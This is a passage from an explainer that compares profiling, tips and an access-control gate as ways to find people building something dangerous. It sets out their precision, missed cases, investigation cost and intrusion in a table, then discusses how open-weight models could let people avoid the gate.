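| Precision | 1 in 125,000 | about 1 in 110 | about 1 in 32 |
| Dangerous people missed, out of 10 | 2 | 2, plus any whom nobody reports | 3 or 4, including the 2 who never meet the gate |
| Cost of investigations | 22,000 staff-years | 20 staff-years | 5 staff-years |
| Intrusion | Collects data on people who have given no cause for suspicion | Names people who may never learn of the report | Requires documents from people who choose to apply |

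The profile misses the fewest builders in this example, but only because the example assumes that builders don't change their behaviour and that the agency can pay for 22,000 staff-years of work. The gate looks best on precision and cost if eight of the 10 builders need to pass through it, as the example also assumes. If open-weight models let six of those eight avoid it, its precision would fall to about 1 in 130, close to that of tips, and it would miss more than eight of the 10.

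Tips can identify some of the people whom access controls miss. A flatmate or former colleague who recognises the danger may report what someone is running on private hardware, even if no company can see it. Access controls can also produce tips, when an employee who handles applications notices that a customer's story doesn't fit the order. The employee has talked to the customer and can ask another question before reporting anyone.
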